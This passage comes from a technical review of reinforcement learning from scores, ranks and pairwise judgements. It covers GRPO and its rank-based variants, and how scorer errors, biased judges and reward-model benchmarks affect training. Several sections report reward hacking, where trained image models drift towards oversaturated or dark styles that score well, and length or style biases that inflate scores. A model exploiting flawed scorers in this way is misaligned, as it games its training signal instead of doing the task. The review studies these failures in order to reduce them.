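The coding experiment used LeetCode problems, with the share of tests passed as the score and 20 reference samples per problem. On the test problems, QRPO's programs passed 32.7% of tests on average, compared with 30.2% for DPO, 26.1% for REBEL, 22.3% for SimPO and 20.9% for the starting model. QRPO's lead over DPO is uncertain because the test set had just over 100 problems. On a validation set of the same size, used to select the best models, DPO scored 31.7% and QRPO 31.6%.

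Matrenok and colleagues also looked for length bias, a tendency to favour longer answers whether or not they are better. For each answer from a trained Llama model, they compared the implicit reward with the answer's length relative to the reference policy's answers to the same prompt. With DPO and SimPO, longer answers had higher implicit rewards, even though SimPO made answers shorter overall. QRPO and REBEL showed hardly any such trend.

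They suggest that ArmoRM's scores reflect its training to counteract length bias, and that converting the scores to preferences loses this correction. This could explain REBEL's result. It fits QRPO less well, because the QRPO model in this comparison came from the Magpie-Air runs, where its quantiles were 0 or 1 and contained no more detail than a preference label. Perhaps the comparison with a reference answer or the form of the loss matters. A weak link between length and implicit reward doesn't guarantee short answers. For Llama on UltraFeedback, correcting for length cut QRPO's win rate from 65.6% to 49.8%, which suggests its answers there were long.

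## Scores, ranks and win rates in online group training

Most of the methods described so far can learn from a stored set of scored outputs. Online training scores the current policy's own outputs and updates the policy before it generates more. Researchers at DeepSeek introduced a widely used online algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in 2024 to train models on mathematics. GRPO standardises the scores within each group of answers. Two of its variants use ranks or win rates instead.

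### How GRPO works

One training step goes as follows:

1. The current policy writes a group of G outputs, often eight, for each prompt in a batch.
2. The scorer gives every output a score.
3. The software subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the output's advantage.
4. An update makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and outputs with negative advantages less likely.
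5. The new policy writes the next outputs.

Step 3 in symbols is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The advantage multiplies the gradient of the output's log-probability, so an advantage of −2 pushes the log-probability down twice as hard as an advantage of 1 pushes it up. *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) points out that every token in an output has the same advantage. A correct final answer therefore also reinforces any mistaken steps that led to it.

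Where PPO compares each score with a critic's prediction, GRPO compares it with the group's mean, so it needs no critic. The full objective is

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where T_i is the length of output i, and ρ is a token's probability under the policy in training divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the group. The clip keeps repeated gradient steps on the same outputs from going too far. With ε = 0.2, an output with a positive advantage stops pushing a token up once the token is 20% more probable than when the policy wrote it. Some versions leave out the KL penalty.

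GRPO was first used with pass-or-fail scores. If one program in a group of eight passes its tests, its advantage is 2.65 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.38. If four pass, each passing program has an advantage of 1 and each failing one −1, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly than a common one. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score equals the mean and the group contributes nothing.

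### Three sets of advantages for the same four scores

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, keep GRPO's loop but replace the standardised scores with evenly spaced ranks. The best output in the group gets an advantage of 2 and the worst gets −2. An output with rank k, counting from the best, gets

$$A=2-\frac{4(k-1)}{G-1}$$

One argument for trusting the order of a reward model's scores more than the gaps between them is that reward models trained on pairs of outputs learn mainly which one people prefer.

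*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains models that generate images, not text. A judge compares every pair of images in the group, each image's win rate becomes its score, and GRPO standardises the win rates as usual. The self-play methods described earlier also reward outputs for their share of wins. A similar, earlier method, *Ranked Reward* (Laterre, Cohen and colleagues, 2018), rewarded a bin-packing agent for beating most of its own recent results.

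Suppose a group has scores of 9.0, 8.9, 8.8 and 2.0, and a pairwise judge gives the same order. The mean score is 7.175 and the standard deviation is 2.99.

| Score | Standardised score (GRPO) | Spaced rank (GOPO) | Win rate | Standardised win rate (Pref-GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | 0.61 | 2 | 1 | 1.34 |
| 8.9 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 8.8 | 0.54 | −0.67 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| 2.0 | −1.73 | −2 | 0 | −1.34 |

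GRPO mostly teaches the policy to avoid outputs like the one that scored 2.0, and treats the other three as about equally good. Training on ranks or win rates makes the output that scored 8.8 less likely, although it is only 0.2 points below the best.

Which is preferable depends on where the scorer makes mistakes. If its ratings of the same output vary by 0.2 points, the order of the top three is largely chance. Swapping the 9.0 and the 8.8 lowers the top output's advantage from 0.61 to 0.54 under GRPO, but from 2 to −0.67 under GOPO. But the 2.0 may also be a mistake. Under GRPO, that one wrong score inflates the standard deviation for the whole group and shrinks the differences between the other outputs' advantages. If that output had scored 8.7, the standardised scores would have been 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

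In a group of G outputs, a single output far from all the others can have a standardised score of up to √(G − 1), which is 1.73 in a group of four and 7.9 in a group of 64. GOPO's rank-based advantages never exceed 2, so in large groups ranking limits the effect of an outlying score much more than standardising does.

The GOPO and Pref-GRPO columns differ only by a constant factor. Without ties or cycles, an output with rank k beats G − k others, so its win rate w is (G − k)/(G − 1). Putting this into GOPO's formula gives

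$$A_{\mathrm{GOPO}}=4w-2=4\big(w-\tfrac12\big)$$

The average win rate in a group is always one half. Both methods therefore subtract the mean win rate, after which GOPO multiplies by 4 and Pref-GRPO divides by the standard deviation. That standard deviation depends only on the size of the group:

$$\mathrm{std}(w)=\sqrt{\frac{G+1}{12(G-1)}}$$

GOPO's advantages are 1.49 times Pref-GRPO's in a group of four and 1.31 times in a group of eight, and the factor approaches 1.15 as the group grows. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) uses a third scale, from −1 to 1, which is half the size of GOPO's. The main difference between GOPO and Pref-GRPO is that GOPO gets its order by sorting individual scores, while Pref-GRPO asks a judge to compare pairs.

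Ties break this equivalence. If the judge cannot separate the top three outputs and records a tie for each comparison between them, each has a win rate of two thirds. The standardised win rates are then 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73, almost the same as GRPO's advantages. A cycle among the top three has the same effect. Recording a tie when the judge can't tell two outputs apart therefore recovers much of the information that ranking discards.

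### The "illusory advantage"

Wang and colleagues began with a problem in training image models, where the scores kept rising while the images got worse. When they trained their model on scores from the reward model HPSv2, it produced heavily oversaturated images from about step 160. With another reward model, UnifiedReward, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style.

Pref-GRPO attributes reward hacking to the division by the standard deviation. Reward models often give similar images nearly identical scores, so the group's standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it turns a trivial difference into a large advantage, which the paper calls an "illusory advantage". Training then reinforces whatever small quirk produced the difference. Win rates spread out between 0 and 1 and have a much larger standard deviation, which the paper argues solves the problem.

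GRPO standardises the scores within each group, so scores of 8.01, 8.00, 7.99 and 7.98 become 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, exactly as 8, 6, 4 and 2 would. The win rates of any four outputs in a strict order standardise to the same values. These win rates have a larger standard deviation than the first set of scores, but this makes no difference because their distances from the mean are larger in the same proportion. After standardisation, the advantages in a group always have a mean square of 1, whether they started as scores or as win rates.

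Ranking therefore still amplifies tiny gaps between scores, if anything more regularly. Under GRPO, two nearly equal scores keep nearly equal advantages when another score in the group is far from both, as in the worked example. Ranking always spaces neighbours equally, however close their scores are.

Whether the amplification does harm depends on the kind of error. Random errors between nearly equal outputs mostly average out, since each output is as likely to gain as to lose. Yu proves that, under the conditions studied, label errors concentrated near ties do not change the direction of the expected update. A consistent bias does not average out. If a scorer adds a thousandth of a point for darkness, the darkest of several otherwise equal images ranks first every time, and both scores and ranks turn that thousandth into a full-sized advantage.

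Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* that an error in the scores changes the standardised scores roughly in proportion to the error divided by the group's standard deviation. They also show that errors of up to η are guaranteed to preserve the order only if the smallest gap between scores exceeds 2η. When scores bunch together, both the standardised scores and the order become unreliable, so switching to ranks does not help.

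In their own setting, the critic's loss can cause bunching. They train a small student model to imitate a stronger teacher, with a critic that learns to score the teacher's answers above the student's. For a given average student score, the critic's loss is lowest when all the student's answers get the same score, but GRPO needs the scores to differ. In one of their runs, about 8.5% of groups had a score standard deviation below 15% of the overall standard deviation.

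Their remedy keeps the sizes of the gaps between scores. It trains the critic to spread each group's scores like samples from a bell curve, then raises the size of each standardised score to a power greater than one. The share of tightly bunched groups fell below 2%, and those that remained consisted of eight identical answers. They report that this produced better students. However, a fixed target for the spread also stretches the scores in groups whose answers hardly differ in quality, so the method shares some of ranking's weakness.

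A more direct remedy, used in a 2025 variant of GRPO called Dr. GRPO, is to skip the division by the standard deviation. The advantages for scores of 8.01, 8.00, 7.99 and 7.98 are then 0.015, 0.005, −0.005 and −0.015, so the group has almost no effect on the policy. The drawback is that the scorer's scale now affects the size of each update, and prompts with widely spread scores dominate the batch.

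### What Pref-GRPO gained on images

Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev, an open model that generates an image by removing noise over a series of steps. Here, a trajectory is that series of steps rather than a string of tokens. They used 5,000 training prompts, with eight images per prompt. The best score-based run used UnifiedReward, which rates one image at a time. Pref-GRPO used a different model, UnifiedReward-Think, to compare pairs of images.

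A control experiment separates the effect of the scorer from the effect of the reward type. It compares the ordinary UnifiedReward scores of the images in each pair and trains on the resulting win rates. UniGenBench and GenEval test whether an image matches its prompt, while PickScore and the aesthetic score measure how good it looks.

| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | Aesthetic score |
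|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 | 6.13 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 | 6.31 |
| Win rates computed from those scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 22.91 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 | 23.02 | 6.52 |

UniGenBench, Wang and colleagues' own benchmark, has 600 prompts and uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to score the images. Pref-GRPO leads by 5.84 points overall, and by more than 12 points on prompts that require logical reasoning or text in the image. It also leads on GenEval and on the quality measures, so the gain is not limited to one benchmark.

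Most of the improvement came with the change of scorer. Converting the same scores into win rates accounts for 0.70 of the 5.84 points, or about an eighth, and for 0.85 of the 3.25 points on GenEval, or about a quarter.

Wang and colleagues interpret the control differently. They see the switch to relative rewards as the key stabilising factor, because the drift towards dark images was much weaker after they converted the scores. This is compatible with the benchmark results, since the conversion may prevent darkening without much improving how well images match their prompts.

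The amplification of tiny gaps does not explain the smaller gain, because it is the same with and without the conversion. The smaller gain may come from the cap that win rates place on extreme scores. In a group of eight, an image that scores far above the rest can have a standardised score of 2.65, but a standardised win rate of at most 1.53. If the dark style occasionally gives an image an unusually high score, win rates limit how strongly training reinforces it. Training on standardised scores capped at 1.53 would test this.

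The larger gain probably comes from better judgements. UnifiedReward-Think generates reasoning before it chooses and processes both images at once, which may make small differences easier to detect. *ReinDriveGen* (2026), a system that generates driving scenes, provides some support for this. Two scorers built on the same frozen image network predicted preferences between pictures of vehicles. The scorer that processed both pictures together was right 95% of the time, compared with 91% for the one that scored them separately. A cleaner test of Pref-GRPO would compare UnifiedReward-Think's pairwise choices with the scores it gives when rating images one at a time.

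Pref-GRPO was also robust to random errors by the judge. Flipping the result of one comparison in ten lowered the UniGenBench score only from 69.46 to 67.92. The comparisons added a modest amount of time in these runs because the judge could process them in parallel. With eight images per prompt, judging took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3. With 16, it took 22 seconds instead of 5.

### What GOPO gained on text

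Choi and colleagues compared GOPO with GRPO on Qwen3 language models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, chat on UltraChat prompts and following precise instructions. Separately trained reward models scored the outputs. Each training step used 128 prompts, with eight outputs per prompt. For summaries and chat, GPT-5 then compared the outputs of the two trained policies on five criteria, and the output that was better on most of them won.

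GOPO had a clear but moderate advantage over GRPO on summaries and a small one on chat. On summaries, the 8-billion-parameter GOPO model won between 52% and 61% of comparisons with the GRPO model at the same training step, averaging 57% over eight checkpoints and three sampling temperatures. The highest win rate for any model was 62%. On UltraChat, the 8-billion-parameter model won between 46% and 59%, averaging 53%, and GRPO was ahead at several checkpoints.

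On held-out prompts, GOPO reached GRPO's best reward in roughly half the training steps, and the judge rated that earlier GOPO policy about as highly as the final GRPO policy. The 8-billion-parameter model took 100 of 200 steps to get there on summaries and 125 of 200 on chat. The smallest model also reached higher scores at earlier checkpoints with GOPO on IFEval, a test of instruction following.

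Part of this speed may have nothing to do with ranking. The mean squared advantage is 1 under GRPO, because that is what standardising does. Under GOPO it is

$$\frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)}$$

which is 1.71 for a group of eight. Choi and colleagues prove that the random part of the gradient has an average squared length that grows by the same factor. They link this to the faster growth of the KL divergence that they saw in training. A GOPO policy thus moves further from the reference in each step, and a larger step is an ordinary way to raise the reward sooner.

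The constant factor also weakens the KL penalty, because GRPO's clipped objective scales with the advantages and the penalty does not. In a group of eight, GOPO's ranks are 1.31 times as large as ranks standardised to a mean square of 1, so the objective has the same optimum as it would with standardised ranks and β divided by 1.31. Optimisers that rescale the gradient, such as Adam, would cancel much of the factor's effect on step size, but not its effect on the balance between reward and penalty.

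The stopping rule does not correct for this. For the larger models, training ended when the GOPO policy reached a fixed KL divergence, and the judge compared it with a GRPO policy trained for the same number of steps. None of the comparisons matched the two policies for KL divergence. Dividing GOPO's advantages by 1.31, or tuning β and the learning rate separately for each method, would show how much of the gain comes from the ranks themselves. The current results show that GOPO learns faster than GRPO at their default settings, but not that ranks are a better signal than scores.

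### When the size of the gap matters

The case for ranks depends on the scorer's gaps being unreliable. With a test suite, the gaps have a definite meaning. Take four programs that pass 100%, 30%, 20% and 10% of their tests:

| Tests passed | Standardised score | GOPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.70 | 2 |
| 30% | −0.28 | 0.67 |
| 20% | −0.57 | −0.67 |
| 10% | −0.85 | −2 |

In a group of four programs where only one works, GRPO raises the probability of the working program and lowers the probability of the three broken ones. GOPO also raises the probability of a broken program that fails most of its tests, because the other two are worse.

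Ties are a more serious problem. GOPO's formula gives every output a different rank, so the software has to order tied outputs arbitrarily. If five programs out of eight pass, the one ranked fifth gets an advantage of −0.29, and training makes a correct program less likely. If all eight fail, GRPO gives them all an advantage of zero, while GOPO assigns advantages from 2 to −2 at random. Giving tied outputs the same rank avoids both problems. But if the only scores are pass and fail, standardising these shared ranks gives exactly the same advantages as standardising the scores.

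More detailed scores help both approaches. *OmniVerifier-C1* (2026) calculates how much of the order a pass-or-fail score preserves. If quality has levels from 0 to K, the probability of level k is q_k, and only the top level passes, the share of unequal pairs that the score puts in the right order is

$$\frac{2q_K(1-q_K)}{1-\sum_k q_k^2}$$

Suppose a program is equally likely to pass any number of ten tests, from none to all. Among pairs of programs that pass different numbers of tests, a reward given only for passing all ten ranks just 18% in the right order, while the share of tests passed ranks every pair correctly. Counting the tests passed therefore matters more than any later choice between scores and ranks, if passing more tests does mean a better program.

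Standardised scores also lose information about magnitude. GRPO keeps the relative sizes of the gaps within a group but discards the group's overall scale. Yu gives an example with two options. The safe one always scores 0. The risky one scores 1 nine times in ten and −20 otherwise, for an average of −1.1. Win rates favour the risky option because it wins nine times in ten. In Yu's simulations, training with GRPO also led to the risky option in all 20 runs. Only the version that subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation led to the safe one.

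A group with four safe and four risky outcomes shows why. About 66% of such groups contain no disaster, and in those each risky outcome has an advantage of 1 and each safe one −1. If one risky outcome is a disaster, its score of −20 gives it an advantage of −2.64, and the other three risky outcomes have 0.46 each. The risky option therefore gains 4 in total when there is no disaster and loses about 1.3 when there is one, which is much less common. Without division by the standard deviation, it gains 2 with no disaster and loses 8.5 with one, which is enough to steer the policy away from the risky option. For an agent that could delete someone's files, whether to divide by the standard deviation may matter more than whether to use scores or ranks.

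### Scores against comparisons with language-model judges

Tasks such as writing research reports and travel plans have no test suite, so a language model has to judge the outputs. In 2026, several teams asked whether the model should rate them one at a time or compare them with each other.

In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made the best-controlled comparison on text. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to research questions on the web and write long answers. The same 72-billion-parameter model judged all the answers, using a checklist written for each question, and only the method of converting its verdicts into rewards differed. In the tournament method, the judge picks winners from small groups instead of comparing every pair of answers. The winners advance and earn points, and the process repeats from one to eight times.

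| Reward | After 600 steps | After 1,100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| One overall score, no division | 36.0 | 37.4 |
| Checklist scores | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| Checklist scores, no division | 37.0 | 37.5 |
| Checklist scores, each standardised separately | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Tournament, average of ten designs | 47.1 | 51.8 |
| Tournament, best design | 52.3 | 55.1 |

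The untrained model's overall score on Deep Research Bench is 32.1. At the first checkpoint, training on win rates gave a score about three and a half points higher than the best method using individual scores. By the second, standardising each checklist item separately had closed the gap. Some of the early advantage of win rates therefore came from faster learning, and some came from how the researchers added up the individual scores.

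The tournaments appear to perform best, but their headline figures are the highest from ten designs. On average, the designs were only about one point ahead of the best individual scores at the second checkpoint. Each result also comes from a single run, so differences of a few points may be chance. At the first checkpoint, one design scored 52.3 with three tournaments per group but 46.3 with four, although extra judgements should hardly lower the score. The same judge provided the rewards and marked the benchmark.

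The rows without division provide a small test of the illusory advantage. With one overall score, ordinary GRPO fell back to the level of the untrained model, while the version without the division kept improving, which fits Wang and colleagues' account. With checklist scores, however, the division helped at both checkpoints. Dropping the division therefore does not reliably prevent the harm that bunched scores can cause.

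Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gain in *ArenaRL*. They rated the same agent runs repeatedly and found that the judge's ratings of one run varied about as much as its ratings of different runs in the group. They therefore rank the runs in a tournament, convert the ranks to evenly spaced rewards and standardise those rewards, which gives the same advantages as Pref-GRPO. On travel planning, their 8-billion-parameter model beat reference answers 41.8% of the time, compared with 16.4% with GRPO, which was no better than before reinforcement learning.

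However, ArenaRL's judge read the agent's reasoning and tool calls as well as the answer, while GRPO's judge read only the answer. A judge that can see a wasted search or a misread timetable has more evidence, whether it is rating or comparing. The benchmark's judges also assessed the reasoning, so GRPO was at a disadvantage in the final test too. The experiment shows that ArenaRL as a whole works, but not how much of the gain comes from ranking.

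ArenaRL's tests of tournament designs show more clearly how win rate varies with the number of comparisons. Comparing all 28 pairs in a group of eight led to a win rate of 32.9%. A knockout tournament with 14 comparisons led to 32.5%. It first compares a reference run, which the agent produced without random sampling, with each of the others, then uses the results to keep strong runs from meeting early. Using only the 7 comparisons with the reference run led to 27.8%.

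Yu's study comes closest to isolating the effect of replacing scores with wins. In six simulated environments, with ten training runs for each claim, agents that learned only which of two attempts went better did as well as agents that saw the numerical returns, within the precision of the experiments. PPO with numerical rewards stayed ahead on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. These were control tasks with exact comparisons, so the result is weak evidence about flawed judges. Yu also found that real language-model judges were 7 to 10 percentage points more accurate when making comparisons than when giving individual scores. But a policy trained with such a judge to land a simulated craft landed far less often than one trained on exact comparisons. Early in training, almost every attempt failed in a similar way, and the judge chose between failures with close to chance accuracy.

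Other researchers prefer to train with individual scores, partly because pairwise judging can produce contradictions and takes more compute. *Think Before You Score* (2026), on image generation, adds that comparing only a few pairs takes less compute but makes an image's reward depend on which other images it happens to be compared with. For long texts, pairwise judging adds considerable training time. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, training took 89 hours with all pairs, 68 with their best early tournament and about 11 with individual scores.

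*Think Before You Score* and *IRPM* (2026) both use preference pairs at an earlier stage, to train a scorer that rates one output at a time. GRPO then uses the scores, and the developer can still choose whether to standardise or rank them.

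## How scoring errors change the order of a fixed set of samples

All the training methods above take the scorer's ranking as given. Before training, we can check how often that ranking is wrong, using a fixed set of outputs and some labels we trust. Even a large error changes the order only if it affects the scores of some outputs to a prompt more than others.

To separate the kinds of error, write the score as

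$$S(x,y)=q(x,y)+c(x)+b\,f(x,y)+\varepsilon$$

Here q is the output's true quality and c(x) is an error shared by all outputs to the prompt. The function f measures a feature such as length, for which the scorer gives b undeserved points per unit. The random error ε changes from one rating to the next. For two outputs to the same prompt, the difference in scores is

$$S_1-S_2=(q_1-q_2)+b\,(f_1-f_2)+(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_2)$$

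The shared error c(x) cancels, as it does when a reward model learns from pairs. The other two errors remain, and extra ratings affect them very differently.

### The chance of a wrong order

Start with random error alone. Suppose output 1 is better by Δ, and each score has an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation σ. The scorer gets the order wrong when ε₂ − ε₁ exceeds Δ. That difference has a variance of σ² + σ² = 2σ², so

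$$P(\text{wrong order})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt2}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With a true gap of 0.5 and σ = 1, the chance is Φ(−0.35), or 36%. If we rate each output eight times and average, the standard deviation of the error falls by a factor of √8. The chance of a wrong order is then Φ(−1), or 16%. Getting it down to 5% takes 22 ratings per output.

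Averaging repeated ratings does not reduce an error that depends on a feature of the output, such as its length, and can make the ranking worse. Suppose the scorer adds 0.3 points for every extra hundred words, and the worse output is 200 words longer. A true gap of 0.5 points in favour of the better output then becomes an apparent gap of −0.1. A single rating of each output gets the order wrong 53% of the time, an average of eight ratings 58%, and an average of a hundred 76%, because averaging reduces the random error that sometimes offset the bias.

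### Why repeated ratings help less than expected

The drop from 36% to 16% assumes a fresh error in every rating. But a judge that overlooks a mistake in a proof will probably overlook it again. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors in two ratings of the same output. The average of n ratings then has an error variance of

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n_{\text{eff}}},\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

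so n ratings are worth only n_eff independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, eight ratings are worth 1.8, and no number of ratings is worth more than two. The table shows the chance of a wrong order when σ = 1.

| True gap | One rating | Eight independent ratings | Eight ratings with ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 43% | 31% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 16% | 32% |
| 1 | 24% | 2% | 17% |
| 2 | 8% | under 0.01% | 3% |

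An ordinary reward model is the extreme case because it gives an output the same score every time, so ρ = 1 and rescoring the output adds no information.

Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, measured how much error survives repetition. Two language models each wrote 128 solutions to problems in maths, code and puzzles, then scored their own solutions. If p is the chance that a scoring procedure ranks a particular wrong solution above a particular right one, then

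$$p=p^2+p\,(1-p)$$

The researchers call p² the squared bias and p(1 − p) the variance. A pair that the model misorders 36% of the time (p = 0.36) contributes 0.13 to the squared bias and 0.23 to the variance. As they used more computation for repeated scoring, the variance kept falling, while the squared bias fell at first and then levelled off. Extrapolating the trend, they estimate that bias makes up 91% to 99% of the remaining ranking error. By that point, the model puts nearly every pair in the same order each time, including the pairs it gets wrong.

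Changing how the model scores solutions can reduce this bias. The SCORPIO method repeatedly shuffles the solutions into groups of four, scores each group together and averages the results. On maths and puzzles, its best accuracy at picking a solution was 2 to 7 percentage points above the strongest alternative, though on code the methods were about equal. On average, its picks were still right 14.3 percentage points less often than a perfect selector's would have been. Larger groups were not always better, since groups of eight increased the bias on code.

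A judge can give the same verdict consistently and still be wrong. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, each judge compared 29 closely matched pairs of answers 50 times, and 13.6% of verdicts differed from that judge's majority verdict for the pair. On average, 11 verdicts were enough to recover the majority of all 50 with 95% probability, but this measures only the judge's agreement with itself. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested.

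Judging each response several times still helps when much of the error is random. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) trained two versions of a 4-billion-parameter judge that checks responses against a list of criteria. With five judgements per response, the two versions averaged 73.5% and 73.8% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 71.7% for their larger teacher model with a single judgement.

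### Using several judges

Different judges probably make different mistakes. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public services, scores varied two to four times as much between three judges as between repeated runs of one judge. Some of that variation does not affect ranking. On one measure, for example, one judge's average score was 0.075 higher than another's, and a constant difference of that kind does not change the order of the samples.

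*CyclicJudge* (2026) gives a variance formula in which more prompts and outputs shrink the random terms, but only more judges shrink the term for judge bias. The formula defines bias relative to the panel's average, so it leaves out any error that all the judges share.

Shared errors are common. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied the formula for n_eff to panels of judges, with ρ as the average correlation between the judges' mistakes. Ten judges built from five open models had ρ = 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at about 92% on pairs from RewardBench 2, but had ρ = 0.56 and were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. On the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, their average accuracy was 71%, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time.

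*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the reference. The nine models were worth about two independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model's 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%, and more sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of that gap. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

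It is less clear how to choose a more independent panel. *SynthAVE* (2026), on product data, found an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families. Its 21 judge configurations were worth only 2.6 independent votes, though the panel beat every individual judge. Hossain and colleagues found this benefit from mixing families on one dataset but not on RewardBench 2. Mixing strong and weak judges also gave uneven results. Adding five open models to six frontier ones raised majority-vote accuracy from 67.3% to 71.3% on the safety data, but on RewardBench 2 the mixed panel did slightly worse than GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

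### Errors that follow style

RM-Bench, a test for reward models, shows how much a feature-linked error can matter. As *RightDiff* (2026) explains, it checks whether a scorer notices small errors in content and whether polished presentation misleads it. In the easy version the better answer is also the more polished one, and in the hard version the worse answer is. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists the accuracy of many reward models, including these:

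| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

The first model does worse than chance on the hard version. If we assume Gaussian errors and the same true gap for every pair, we can estimate the effect of style from the difference in accuracy between the easy and hard versions. Polish affects the first model's scores about 1.4 times as much as correct content does, and the last model's scores about an eighth as much. These ratios are rough because real pairs vary, but they show that newer reward models can be much less sensitive to style without being larger.

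If the benchmark had mixed the easy and hard pairs, the first model's accuracy would have been about 66%. Its errors would look like ordinary noise, and a developer might try to reduce them by collecting more ratings.

### Why a high accuracy can mislead

Accuracy on pairs also depends on how many of the pairs are easy. Suppose 80% of a benchmark's pairs have a true gap of 3σ and the rest have a gap of 0.25σ. The scorer orders 98% of the easy pairs and 57% of the close ones correctly, so its overall accuracy is 90%. If a policy's own outputs mostly differ by 0.25σ, the scorer's accuracy on them will be closer to 57%.

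Correlation across a whole dataset is even less informative. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts. The scores' correlation with the reference ratings was 0.47, but it fell to 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average, because much of the agreement was about which prompts had good responses. The judge picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. Its choices achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would bring over random choice.

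Finding the best output is also a different task from ordering the whole list. Suppose there are five outputs, which form ten pairs. One scorer always ranks the best output first but orders the other four at random, so it gets 70% of pairs right on average. Another orders everything correctly except that it swaps the top two, so it gets 90% of pairs right but never ranks the best output first. The second scorer may still be the better one for a training method that uses every rank.

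Adding candidates also makes a scorer less likely to rank the best output first. If a scorer with Gaussian errors gives the best output a higher score than any one alternative 90% of the time, it ranks that output first among four candidates 78% of the time, and among sixteen only 53%.

### What current benchmarks measure

RewardBench (2024) mostly uses pairs and is now too easy to distinguish between good scorers. Some reward models may also have trained on data that overlaps with it, so *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* leaves RewardBench out of one of its averages. In that paper's comparison, one Skywork reward model scores 93.8% on RewardBench but between 56% and 61% on three newer tests. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after training.

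*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes the task harder by requiring the scorer to find one good response among four, so chance accuracy is 25%. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of them new questions from real users. Five of its parts cover factuality, precise instructions, maths, safety and staying on topic. The sixth, called Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Here the scorer must put every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be wider than the spread among the right ones. Ties is one of the few tests that measure the size of score gaps as well as the order of responses.

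The best reward model on this benchmark in 2025, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on precise instructions. It was still second in the comparison in *Skill-RM* (2026). Malik and colleagues found that models leading the original RewardBench scored 20 or more points lower on the new one. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best among the general language models they tested as judges, at 79.5%, and beat the Skywork model on maths by 89.8% to 77.6%. The figure of about 92% for the latest frontier judges is for pairs, so it is not comparable with these best-of-four results.

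Other benchmarks more closely resemble particular uses. According to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), one part of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) supplies 32 responses to each of 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, so it can test selection from a large group. For agents that operate a computer, *OSReward* (2026) reports that the best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, assessed 89.7% of runs correctly, and cites about 90% as a common minimum for use in training.

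A reward model's benchmark score predicts how well it picks the best of several answers better than it predicts how well it trains a policy. Malik and colleagues had each of 113 reward models choose among 16 answers from one language model, on seven sets of tasks. The average result correlated at 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score. They then used 17 of the reward models to train policies with PPO. Reward models with benchmark scores from about 50% to 69% led to similarly good policies, provided they suited the training setup. But some of the highest-scoring ones gave poor results because they came from a different base model than the policy or had been trained on different kinds of prompts. The outputs in RewardBench 2 come from 20 models and a few human writers, so the benchmark does not measure how well a reward model distinguishes between the outputs of one particular policy.

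### An accurate scorer can still teach slowly

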